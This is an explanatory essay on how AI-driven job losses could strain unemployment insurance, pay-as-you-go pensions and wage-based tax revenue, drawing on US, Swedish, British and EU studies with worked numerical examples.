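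In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, somewhat as union-linked funds do in Denmark. He aims partly to rebuild unions, whose share of the workforce is at a record low. Their low membership also makes them an odd choice to run a program that has to work well within a few months, since most displaced office workers have never dealt with a union.

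### Would longer benefits keep people from working?

In *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm reject most of these plans. They argue that earlier programmes did little for the workers they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else, and that such programmes could now leave millions idle. Ljungqvist and Sargent's model gives their worry about idleness respectable theoretical support.

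American evidence suggests a much smaller effect than that model does. After 2008 Congress extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. Rothstein estimated in 2011 that the extensions had raised the unemployment rate, then about 9 percent, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up, so that part should not be counted against the policy.

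In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu likewise calls such effects "generally limited", and adds that they matter less if jobs are scarce throughout the economy. When 100 people compete for 60 vacancies, one person can get a job by searching harder, but 40 will still be without one. This argument is weaker if AI destroys office jobs while builders and carers are in short supply. A benefit that let people wait years for their old kind of work would then do real harm. American experience with 99 weeks of benefits is also little evidence about the effects of benefits without an end date.

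Wage insurance avoids the problem by paying only people who work, and Danish-style compulsory job programmes reduce it. Edwards suggests letting people choose a public job instead of benefits, perhaps with the census or an expanded AmeriCorps (the federal service programme). That would help when private employers were not hiring, although few displaced analysts could count on a public job that used their skills.

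### A guaranteed income

Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would call for something other than unemployment insurance. Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at the AI developer Google DeepMind, assess eleven candidate policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. The policies are for a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Jacobs and Imas rate each policy on welfare and resilience, the power it leaves to citizens, feasibility, and durability, which is how well it holds up across scenarios. Their essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform whose essays do not represent Google's official view.

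A DeepMind research paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 policies and scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends starting with the policies that governments would regret least if they guessed wrong, and builds its strategy around a negative income tax. Its assessments come from an automated system of several AI agents, so they are closer to organised opinion than to a test of how people would behave.

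A negative income tax pays people whose income is low and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. Suppose the guarantee is $15,000 a year and the government takes back 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $15,000. Someone who earns $20,000 gets $7,000, for a total income of $27,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $37,500. Nobody has to prove that AI took her job, or that she ever had one, so the translator and the graduate are covered. Total spending rises automatically as more people need support, and payments continue if the jobs never return.

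But the guarantee would replace little of a displaced professional's income. The analyst would receive $1,250 a month, less than a fifth of her old pay. Washington's unemployment insurance would give her more in total if she were out of work for less than 16 months, and California's would if she were out of work for less than about nine. The guarantee would also go to millions of low earners whom AI had not affected. That is part of its appeal, but it also accounts for most of the cost. In four American experiments between 1968 and 1982, people who received a negative income tax worked somewhat less.

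Marinescu proposes combining the two approaches. Her "AI Adjustment Insurance" would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and the government would also pay a small universal benefit. If the disruption proved brief, the insurance would provide most of the support. If jobs stayed scarce, the government could enlarge the universal benefit. The insurance would still have the eligibility problem that worries the Economic Policy Institute.

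### Rehearsing a crisis

Between April 2025 and May 2026, the research institute RAND ran 26 games in which people from government, business and civil society had to respond to an economic crisis caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs quickly enough to overwhelm the safety net. Its overall finding is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

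The games are some evidence about readiness for a severe crisis, because players who know how government works could not find an existing programme equal to the task. They are not evidence that such a crisis is likely, because RAND designed the scenarios to be severe. The experience of 2020 supports the players' concerns about administration more than those about money, since Congress found the money within two weeks but the states could not calculate a top-up. AI Frontiers recommends spending now on labour market data, simpler benefit systems and the means to pay people quickly, which a government would need whether it eventually chose longer benefits, wage insurance or a guaranteed income.

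## Pensions tied to wages or prices

Most governments pay today's pensions mainly out of taxes on today's wages, an arrangement called pay-as-you-go. A clerk who loses her job to software at 62 may never find another. The pension system then loses the contributions her employer paid for her, and it may soon have to start paying her a pension.

Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*, a briefing from an American group that campaigns against deficits, gives the tax rate that such a scheme needs:

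tax rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) ÷ (workers ÷ pensioners)

If the average pension is 40 percent of the average wage and there are four workers for each pensioner, the scheme needs 10 percent of wages. With three workers per pensioner it needs about 13 percent, and with two it needs 20 percent. Job losses from AI would reduce the number of workers per pensioner. The size of pensions relative to wages depends on how pensions are indexed.

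### Setting a pension and raising it

A government has to choose an index twice, once to calculate a person's first pension and once to raise it each year. The United States uses wages for the first pension and prices for the raises. Sweden uses wages for both, but subtracts 1.6 percentage points from each yearly raise and pays a higher first pension in return. Britain's new state pension is a flat amount for anyone with enough years of contributions. Under the triple lock policy, the government raises it every April by average earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest.

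Suppose a woman retires on $20,000 a year when the average wage is $50,000, and prices rise 2 percent a year. The table shows her pension after ten years in three economies. In the first, wages rise 6 percent a year. In the second, wages rise only as fast as prices, while GDP grows 4 percent a year after inflation and owners of capital receive all the gains. In the third, wages fall 3 percent a year. The dollar amounts are in the prices of the year she retired, and the percentages are her pension as a share of the average wage.

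| | Raised with wages | Raised with prices | Triple lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wage growth | $29,400 (40%) | $20,000 (27%) | $29,400 (40%) |
| Flat wages, fast GDP growth | $20,000 (40%) | $20,000 (40%) | $21,000 (42%) |
| Falling wages | $12,100 (40%) | $20,000 (66%) | $21,000 (69%) |

The pensioner never does badly under the triple lock, but workers might. If wages lose 40 percent of their buying power, there are three workers per pensioner, and every pension follows the same path as hers, the tax rate on wages has to rise from 13 to 23 percent. If pensions follow wages instead, the tax rate stays at 13 percent, but she loses 40 percent of her buying power at an age when she can hardly go back to work.

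When wages are flat and GDP grows fast, the choice among the three indexes makes little difference, because none of them follows GDP. A pension bill of 6 percent of GDP shrinks to about 4 percent in ten years. Payrolls shrink just as fast relative to GDP, so the pension fund's accounts look normal while workers and pensioners both fall behind owners of capital.

The triple lock gets expensive when wages and prices rise quickly in different years. Suppose prices rise 8 percent and wages 3 percent in one year, and prices rise 2 percent and wages 7 percent in the next. Wages and prices have each risen about 10 percent over the two years, but the pension has risen almost 16 percent.

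Britain suspended the earnings part of the triple lock for April 2022. Average earnings had jumped by more than 8 percent in a year, partly because people were returning to full pay after the pandemic and partly because many low-paid jobs had disappeared. Pensions rose with prices instead, by 3.1 percent. If AI eliminated low-paid jobs, it could push up average earnings in the same way.

Linking pensions to total pay would avoid the deficit in the pension scheme with 80 workers, where average pay rose while total pay fell. But Settergren's *Comments on automatic balancing mechanism in Swedish earnings related pension system* (2019) suggests that a link to average pay gives more social stability, because the incomes of retirees and workers then move together. With a link to total pay, pensioners fall behind the people who still have work.

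### The American error of 1972

Until 1972, Congress raised Social Security pensions by voting on each increase. The programme's actuaries projected its finances as if wages would never rise. Whenever wages rose, the programme took in more than projected, and Congress could spend the extra money on pensioners. Between early 1968 and September 1972, Congress raised benefits by 52 percent while prices rose 23 percent.

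In 1971 an advisory council recommended that projections include future wage growth, which immediately produced a large projected surplus. *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue*, by Kelley and Humphreys, reports that on 28 June 1972 Senator Frank Church proposed adding a 20 percent benefit increase, with automatic increases in later years, to an urgent bill on the federal debt limit. Both houses passed it two days later, without the usual committee review.

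The automatic increases protected people who had already retired from inflation, as intended. But the law adjusted future retirees' benefits for inflation twice, because it raised the percentages in the benefit formula in line with prices, then applied them to wages that were also rising with prices.

A simplified formula shows the effect. Suppose a pension equals 60 percent of the first $200 of a worker's monthly pay and 20 percent of the rest. Someone who earned $400 gets $120 plus $40, or 40 percent of her pay. Each year, the law increases both percentages by the rate of inflation. These are the results for people who retire later on the same relative wage:

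| | Wages rise 5%, prices 2.75% | Wages and prices both rise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay after one year | $420 | $440 |
| Pension at the old percentages | $164 | $168 |
| Pension at the increased percentages | $169 | $185 |
| Pension as a share of pay after one year | 40.1% | 42.0% |
| The same share after ten years | 42% | 72% |

The formula pays a lower percentage on higher wages, which slows the growth of pensions as pay rises. At the rates the actuaries assumed in 1972, 5 percent wage growth and 2.75 percent inflation, this almost cancels out the increase in the percentages. If wages and prices both rise 10 percent, workers are no better off, but pensions still grow relative to pay. If all wages and prices doubled, a new pension in this example would triple, from $160 to $480.

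Biggs (2026), in *It’s Fine to Embrace FDR’s Vision of Social Security*, notes that inflation averaged 8.7 percent from 1973 to 1982 while real wages fell. According to Conversable Economist's *When Social Security Went Haywire in the 1970s* (2026), which summarises his work, the replacement rate for a medium earner rose from 29 percent around 1970 to 51 percent by 1980. Increases that Congress had voted for account for part of that rise, but the faulty formula could have raised the rate much further. The Concord Coalition shows that, depending on wages and prices, the formula could have given average earners from 37 to 79 percent of their final pay by 2052, and people on half the average wage up to 130 percent.

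In 1974 the programme's trustees reported that taxes would have to rise by 27 percent to pay for promised benefits over the next 75 years. A panel of outside experts soon raised that estimate to 55 percent. The panel blamed falling birth rates for about half of the problem and the formula for the other half, saying that it "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation".

Congress fixed the formula in December 1977. Officials now scale up a worker's past earnings by the growth in average wages since she earned them, then apply fixed percentages. The pay thresholds in the formula also rise with average wages. Once she becomes eligible, increases follow prices instead. If wages and prices double, a new pension doubles too. Snee and Ross, in *Social Security Amendments of 1977*, credit the change with removing more than half of the long-range deficit. Together with higher taxes and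 other measures, the change reduced the deficit from over 8 percent of taxable payroll to under 1.5 percent.

The fix came five years after the mistake and did not apply to anyone born before 1917. Many people born slightly later received noticeably smaller pensions than their older neighbours and felt cheated. The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue later found no evidence that Congress had singled them out, since Congress had meant to reduce benefits for all future retirees. The replacement rate for medium earners settled at about 40 percent, still well above its level in the 1960s. Biggs calculates that if the rate had stayed at its 1969 level, the average new pension in 2026 would be about 25 percent lower.

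Congress also considered linking first pensions to prices, as a second expert panel recommended in 1976. That would have cost less, and Congress could have voted for extra increases when it had the money. But if wages rose 6 percent a year and prices 2 percent, price-linked first pensions would fall from 40 percent of the average wage to 27 percent in ten years. The idea still comes up whenever Social Security is short of money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* examines several versions. Under current law, an AI boom that doubled wages would eventually double first pensions too, so the country cannot rely on wage growth to make them affordable.

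### Sweden's automatic brake

Sweden wanted a pension system that could correct itself without a vote in the middle of a crisis. Workers contribute 16 percent of their pay, which funds current pensions, and the government records each worker's contributions in an account that exists only on paper. Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden’s Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, explain that the government credits each account with interest equal to the growth of average earnings. When a worker retires, officials convert the balance into a yearly pension based on life expectancy, so if people live longer, new retirees automatically start with smaller pensions.

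Each year, officials also calculate a balance ratio:

balance ratio = (value of contributions + reserve funds) ÷ pensions owed

If the ratio falls below 1, a "brake" reduces both the interest on workers' accounts and the yearly increase in pensions. Once the ratio recovers, larger increases make up for these reductions.

The brake first came into play after the stock market crash of 2008, when the reserve funds lost 21.3 percent. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, gives the figures in billions of kronor:

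(6,477 + 707) ÷ 7,428 = 0.967

Pensions had risen 4.5 percent in 2009. Weak wage growth was already going to reduce them by 1.3 percent in 2010, and the brake would have made that 4.6 percent. In October 2009, before the brake had cut a single pension, parliament softened it by valuing the reserve funds at their average over three years. Projections at the time showed these changes in pensions:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Level in 2012 (2009 = 100) |
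|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | −4.6% | −1.7% | +0.8% | 94.5 |
| New rule | −3.0% | −2.8% | −0.5% | 93.8 |

The new rule spread the loss over a longer period but did not make it smaller. Several government agencies objected that the change would make the balance ratio less accurate. With or without the new rule, poorer pensioners had some protection because the guaranteed minimum pension rises when the earnings-related pension falls. About 43 percent of retirees received at least part of this guaranteed pension.

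Barr and Diamond argue that the brake treats pensioners worse than workers. In their example, wages grow 5 percent a year, and the brake lowers the interest rate to 4 percent for two years, followed by two years at a catch-up rate of 6 percent. A worker who starts with 1,000 kronor and adds 100 a year ends up with 1,672 kronor, slightly more than the 1,668 she would have had without the brake, because she has more in her account when the higher rate applies. A pensioner who starts on 100 kronor a year gets back to her normal pension in the fourth year but never recovers the 4 kronor she missed. Barr and Diamond suggest applying the brake to only a fifth of wage growth for retirees. The 2010 cut under the original rule would then have been 1.9 percent instead of the 4.5 percent they estimated, though the brake might have had to stay on for longer.

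AI could trigger the brake even during a stock market boom. Contributions made up nine-tenths of the system's assets in 2008, and shares were only about 60 percent of the reserve funds. Suppose share prices had doubled that year while a tenth of workers lost their jobs and average wages stayed the same. The ratio would have been

(6,477 × 0.9 + 707 × 1.6) ÷ 7,428 = 0.937

and pensions would have had to fall by about 6 percent relative to wages. The brake is therefore flexible as a way to keep the fund solvent, but brittle as a way to give old people a steady income.

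In August 2025 the parties that oversee Sweden's pension system agreed to add a "gas" to go with the brake, and parliament has now approved it, according to the pensions magazine IPE. When the balance ratio exceeds 1.15, the system can pay out the excess. The Swedish Pensions Agency's *Tre scenarier 2025* explains that pensions could then rise faster than average incomes, for example after unusually good investment returns. Pensioners would share in an AI boom this way only if the returns outweighed any loss of contributions.

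### The cap on taxable pay

Social Security can also lose money when payrolls are growing, because its 12.4 percent tax, which workers and employers split, applies to each worker's pay only up to a cap. The cap was $176,100 in 2025, according to the Social Security Trustees' *2025 OASDI Trustees Report*. It normally rises with average wages.

Consider 100 workers, of whom 90 earn $60,000 and ten earn $300,000. AI raises their combined pay by 10 percent, and the cap rises by the same proportion:

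| | Before AI | Everyone gets 10% more | The top ten get all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay | $8.40 million | $9.24 million | $9.24 million |
| Pay below the cap | $7.16 million | $7.88 million | $7.34 million |
| Social Security tax | $888,000 | $977,000 | $910,000 |

If the top ten get all the gains, revenue grows by only 2.5 percent. But the average wage rises 10 percent, and the first pensions of people about to retire rise with it, including those whose pay never changed. Without a cap, the tax would raise $1.15 million, though it would collect nothing from owners of capital.

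Dynan and colleagues point out that when income shifts towards the richest fifth of people, the federal pension fund loses payroll tax revenue but the government collects more income tax, because the income tax takes a larger share of high incomes. Congress could spend the extra income tax on pensions, but it would have to vote to do so.

### Would faster growth pay for pensions?

Federal debt is about as large as a year's GDP, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that it will reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate how much lower it would be in each of their four scenarios if Congress changed nothing:

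| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Reduction in debt, in points of GDP | Debt in 2056, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for all | 16% | 39 | 136% |
| Rising inequality | 16% | 49 | 126% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 16% | 49 | 126% |
| Major permanent job loss | 35% | 49 | 126% |
| Major permanent job loss, but high earners share the gains | 35% | 94 | 81% |

Inequality helps the budget in these estimates because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The result for the scenario in which new jobs emerge is probably too favourable, because it assumes that other workers make up for the lost labour and leaves out extra benefits for people who lose their jobs.

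In the scenario with major permanent job loss, faster growth does not reduce debt any further, because the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay less tax on it. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 10 percent on the returns from new investment and 28 percent on unusually high profits and the returns from existing assets. Averaging the two and allowing for tax evasion gives 15 percent. If high earners shared the gains, the government would collect 25.9 percent instead, and debt would fall by nearly twice as much. People out of work for years would also build up smaller pensions, so the savings would come from leaving them poorer in old age.

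In the scenario with gains for all, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates on it. Tax revenue adds the last 2, mainly because inflation-linked tax brackets rise more slowly than incomes.

The lagging spending includes price-linked pensions and many services whose budgets Congress sets each year, from defence to scientific research. In the projection, those budgets shrink from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Suppose an agency can pay 100 inspectors, and AI raises wages by 16 percent more than the agency's budget allows for. The agency can then afford only 86 inspectors, who will get less done in total unless AI also makes each of them more productive.

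If voters insisted that pensions and services keep pace with the economy, the 30 points would disappear, and debt would be only 9 points lower than without the extra growth. If they also refused to let taxes take a growing share of income, debt would be only 7 points lower, at 168 percent of GDP, even though the country was 16 percent richer. A government could reasonably decide that protecting pensioners from poverty matters more than giving them a fixed share of rising wages, and keep part of the saving. But it would be choosing to let retirees fall behind workers, so it could not accurately claim that AI had paid for their pensions.

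The CBO's projection assumes restraint that Congress may not show. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, estimate that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP by 2056, rather than 175 percent, if Congress extended temporary tax cuts and maintained government services. That 36-point difference is nearly as large as the debt reduction from AI in the scenario with gains for all.

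Interest rates are also uncertain. Dynan and colleagues expect them to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If they did not rise, debt would be another 12 points lower. However, heavy borrowing to build data centres and power stations could push rates higher than expected.

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look only ten years ahead and include effects that Dynan and colleagues leave out, such as longer lives and higher defence spending. An exceptional rise in productivity could reduce the yearly deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP, but they estimate that the side effects of AI could undo more than half of that reduction, leaving the deficit above 4 percent.

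*AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives some of the amounts behind this estimate. Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036, and an arms race over AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over the decade. If AI proved highly disruptive, about 6 million fewer people would be working by 2036. Better medicine could also mean 3 million more people of retirement age.

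Those last two changes would strain any pay-as-you-go pension. In a scheme with 180 million workers, 60 million pensioners and an average pension of 40 percent of the average wage, the changes would raise the tax rate needed to fund pensions from 13.3 to 14.5 percent. Sweden's rules would offset part of this by reducing starting pensions as life expectancy rose. Social Security has no such rule, so Congress would have to vote on higher taxes, lower benefits or a later retirement age.

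Congress will probably face that choice before AI's effects on the budget are clear, because Social Security's trust fund is due to run out in 2032. If Congress relied on the most favourable growth projections and they proved wrong, it would have to find the missing money later, and people near retirement would have less time to adjust.

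## Taxes that depend on wages

Wages pay for much more than pensions. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, estimates that taxes on labour raise about two-thirds of US federal revenue. How much money a tax on wages brings in depends on total pay:

total pay = labour share × GDP

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent, but GDP is 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If GDP without AI is 100, total pay is 60 without AI and 0.452 × 132.4, or 59.8, with it. A flat tax on wages would therefore raise almost the same revenue with AI as without it.

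Income from capital rises from 40 to 72.6. If a government taxes wages at 37 percent and capital income at 20 percent, its revenue rises 21 percent, from 30.2 to 36.7. The economy grows 32 percent, so revenue falls from 30.2 to 27.7 percent of GDP. The government can buy more than before, and it could be in serious trouble only if its expenses grow as fast as the economy.

### The optimists' case

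Tabarrok thinks people worry too much about the labour share and too little about growth. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, he calculates how far the share could fall over ten years before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. He assumes that without AI the economy grows 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to a rate g, the lowest safe share is

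60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))¹⁰

At 5 percent growth this is about 45 percent, and at 10 percent growth it is 28 percent. Tabarrok then applies the calculation to three views of AI:

| | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed to make up workers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces little work and adds little growth | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| AI also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
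| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

The transfer in the third case is smaller than the 9 percent of GDP that cognitive workers would need in the extreme scenario, even though the third case sounds catastrophic for workers. This is partly because Tabarrok adds all workers together, so a builder's raise cancels out an analyst's loss. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to workers as a group. It also assumes that growth accompanies the displacement. If AI pushed the labour share down to 22.9 percent and growth reached only 5 percent, the transfer would be 22 percent of GDP.

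ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, applies similar reasoning to tax revenue in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*. It starts from a labour share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion. For revenue to drop below $4.7 trillion, the labour share would have to fall to about 52 percent in the first year and 47 percent in the second, and keep falling to 21 percent by the tenth. The share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, so ITIF considers such a collapse close to implausible. It expects most displaced workers to find other jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology.

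ITIF's thresholds are so low partly because they only require revenue to stay at $4.7 trillion. The calculation requires GDP to grow more than 4 percent a year, which must include inflation, since real US growth has averaged about half that. If prices rose 2 percent a year, the same revenue would buy 18 percent less after ten years, and it would fall from about 17 to 11 percent of GDP. With 2 percent growth and no inflation, the same method gives a tenth-year threshold of about 39 percent instead of 21. However, the method is too pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out the extra tax on profits that replace wages.

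David Autor and B. N. Kausik argue that wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if workers have enough capital to work with. Cheap machines make the whole product cheaper, so firms sell more of it and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do.

The effect of automation on wages depends heavily on whether the stock of capital can grow. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model the European Union's economy with and without extra capital. When firms can rent as many machines as they want at the old price, automation raises wages by 2.8 percent. When the stock of machines cannot grow, their rental price rises, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, and the same automation cuts wages by 9 to 10 percent. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading the second case as the short run, which matters most if automation is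 fast.

### Why growth may not balance the budget

A school that pays its teachers no more than it did ten years ago will lose them to employers that pay better. So when machines raise productivity and wages elsewhere, the school has to raise pay too, and its costs rise even if each teacher has the same number of pupils. William Baumol described this problem in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. European governments are exposed to it because they pay for most health care and education out of taxes.

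Bastani and colleagues combine this cost problem with the lower tax on capital. Their measure is the primary deficit, which leaves out interest on debt. As a share of value added (roughly GDP before sales taxes), it equals

spending on public services
− (tax rate on labour × labour share)
− (tax rate on capital × capital share)
− (tax rate on consumption × private consumption)
− other taxes, after subtracting other spending

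In the EU in 2023, public services took 18.3 percent of value added and private consumption, in the model, the other 81.7 percent. The labour share was 51.9 percent, counting only the pay of employees. Governments took 37 percent of labour income and 19.6 percent of capital income, and the consumption tax added 19.6 percent to prices. These three taxes therefore raised

19.2 + 9.4 + 16.0 = 44.6

percent of value added. After paying for services, governments had 26.3 percent left for pensions, other benefits and everything else.

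In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and another 2.5 percent in public services. Each newly automated task costs 20 percent less at first. If the two sectors kept their relative sizes, the labour share would fall by

0.817 × 5 + 0.183 × 2.5 ≈ 4.5 points

Governments collect 17.4 cents less on a euro of capital income than on a euro of pay, so the shift of 4.5 percent of value added from pay to capital income costs them about 0.8 percent of value added in revenue (4.5 × 0.174).

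How spending changes depends on how much health care, schooling and other services governments provide. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, services grow as much as households would want if they had to pay the full cost. In the other, the number of operations, school places and hours of care stays the same.

| | Services follow demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
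| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect of lower taxes on capital (points of value added) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Effect of spending on services (points of value added) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Change in the deficit (points of value added) | +0.87 | −1.54 |

(The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding. The spending effect includes changes in consumption tax revenue.)

Cost disease is a small part of the problem, because public services become only 1.5 percent more expensive relative to private goods. The deficit rises in the first column mainly because spending keeps pace with the economy and tax revenue doesn't. Capital income grows by 23 percent and wages by only 2.8 percent, so most of the growth is in capital income, which governments tax lightly.

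The saving in the second column depends on people getting no more medical care or teaching than before while private consumption grows 17 percent, and voters may not accept that. Between the two extremes, governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, though services would then grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

Automating public services faster does not close the gap either. When services follow demand, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if private firms automate another 5 percent of tasks and public services automate none, and by 0.92 points if public services also automate 5 percent. Automation makes each operation or lesson cheaper, but the extra income goes to owners of capital, and richer households want more services. An AI tool that makes a doctor more productive without taking over her tasks reduces the deficit, because it lowers the cost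 of care without changing the labour share.

The change in the deficit also depends on how fast cash benefits grow. These benefits cost 17.6 percent of value added in 2023, and the main results assume that they grow as fast as the economy. Their share would fall by about 2.0 points if governments raised them only with prices, or by 1.5 points if governments raised them with wages. Either saving would more than cover the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. It would come from letting pensioners and other recipients fall behind owners of capital, much like the American saving that Dynan and colleagues estimate.

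These shocks are moderate. The main scenario resembles the change between 1975 and 2012, when the labour share of companies around the world fell by about 5 points. Doubling the automation in both sectors doubles the increase in the deficit to 1.77 points. In the model, everyone also stays employed. If automation put people out of work, governments would lose taxes on their pay and spend more on benefits, so the deficit could rise considerably more.

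### Differences between European countries

The deficit rises in all 27 EU countries if services follow demand, and falls in all of them if services stay the same. The size of the increase depends mostly on how much more heavily a country taxes labour than capital. Slovakia taxes labour 29 percentage points more than capital, and its deficit rises by 1.43 percent of value added. In Luxembourg the difference is about 7 points and the rise is 0.41 percent. The Netherlands has a similarly small difference and is also among the least affected.

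A country could therefore protect its budget in advance by bringing its tax rates on labour and capital closer together, either by raising taxes on capital or by lowering taxes on labour and replacing the lost revenue from other sources. It would not need to predict how fast AI will advance, because the gap between the rates affects the deficit only once income starts to shift from labour to capital.

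Some of the country results depend on how statisticians classify income. Greece has many self-employed people, whose income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their shops and equipment. Bastani and colleagues treat all of it as capital income, which makes Greece the second most affected country. When they count two-thirds of it as pay, Greece drops to twenty-third. Ireland ranks fifth partly because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes its economy look more capital-intensive than it is.

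### When the owners live abroad

A Spanish insurer that replaces claims clerks with software may well rent it from an American company. Some of the money that used to pay the clerks then leaves Spain. The government loses the tax on their wages and the consumption tax they paid when they spent those wages.

Bastani and colleagues test a case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds. If each government taxes only the capital income of its own residents, the deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, over three times as much as in the main scenario. The rise is nearly the same at both extremes of how governments set the level of services, because residents' income grows only through wages and so they want almost no extra services.

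The 2.9-point figure is based on cash benefits and other spending growing as fast as total output. Residents' income grows much more slowly, so a government that noticed this would probably spend less. Taxing capital where firms use it would also limit the rise in the deficit, to 0.8 points if services follow demand and 0.2 points if they are fixed. But taxing the machines where they run would not be enough if the data centre is in another country, and the foreign owner might charge more to make up for the tax.

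### Four outcomes for the United States

The federal government has no general sales tax, so it depends on income more than European governments do. Estimates of how much of its revenue comes from labour vary with the definition. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for RAND by Price and Suresh (2026), reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes raised 84 percent of revenue in 2024. That figure includes income tax on dividends and capital gains, which Wenger's estimate of two-thirds leaves out. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts labour's contribution at about three-quarters. In Britain, income tax and national insurance contributions provided a smaller share of revenue, 42 percent in 2024–25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

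Wenger reports an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of American work hours over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest, and they pay much more tax than the average worker. Tax revenue would fall if income shifted from higher-paid to lower-paid workers, even if total pay stayed the same. For example, if an analyst with a 30 percent marginal tax rate loses $20,000 in pay and a builder with a 15 percent marginal rate gains $20,000, the government loses $3,000.

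RAND's researchers find that how much revenue the government would lose depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices, which gives four scenarios. In a simplified example, an analyst earns $200,000, and she and her employer pay $80,000 in tax on it. Software that costs $20,000 a year to run then replaces her. The table shows how much tax the government collects in each scenario, assuming that any new job she finds pays $120,000 and brings in $36,000 in tax.

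| | One supplier charges almost $200,000 | Competition pushes the price down to $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She finds a new job | $73,800 | $36,000 |
| She finds no job | $37,800 | $0 |

In the first column, the supplier makes a profit of $180,000 and pays the 21 percent corporate tax on it. The government would need a rate of about 44 percent to recover the full $80,000 from the profit alone. Price and Suresh likewise conclude that corporate rates would have to roughly double to match those on labour. In the second column, nobody makes the profit, because rival firms all buy cheap software and cut their prices. Customers gain $180,000 a year, but the government has no tax on their savings. (If they spend the savings on something else, some taxable income reappears there.)

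Price and Suresh simulate these scenarios for a loss of 10 percent of jobs and for the hypothetical replacement of all human labour. They draw these conclusions:

- If workers find new jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget is still comparable to a recession.
- If AI is expensive and workers do find new jobs, profits add to corporate tax revenue, but each dollar that moves from pay to profit brings in less tax.
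- If AI is expensive and workers find no jobs, higher profits do not make up for the lost taxes on pay. Households also spend less, which hurts other businesses.
- If AI is cheap and workers find no jobs, the government loses taxes on pay and may lose corporate taxes too, because software undercuts existing firms.

In the scenarios where prices fall, tax revenue can shrink in dollars even when the country produces as much as before, but the federal debt does not shrink. Price and Suresh therefore recommend that the government or the central bank keep total spending from falling, though cautiously, because borrowing to do so would add to the debt.

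They also recommend relying more on corporate and excise taxes, stopping companies from moving patents and software to foreign subsidiaries to avoid tax, and planning a source of income for people who cannot find work. They suggest that the government consider regulation, a special tax or even nationalisation if a few firms make enormous profits. Wenger describes two aims for tax reform, which are to encourage employers to hire people and to find revenue that does not depend on wages. The second is useful in all four scenarios, but the first does little good if AI becomes so cheap that no plausible tax cut would make a person competitive.

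Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030, but by less if more of the gains go to capital. The top tax rate is 37 percent on pay, compared with 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

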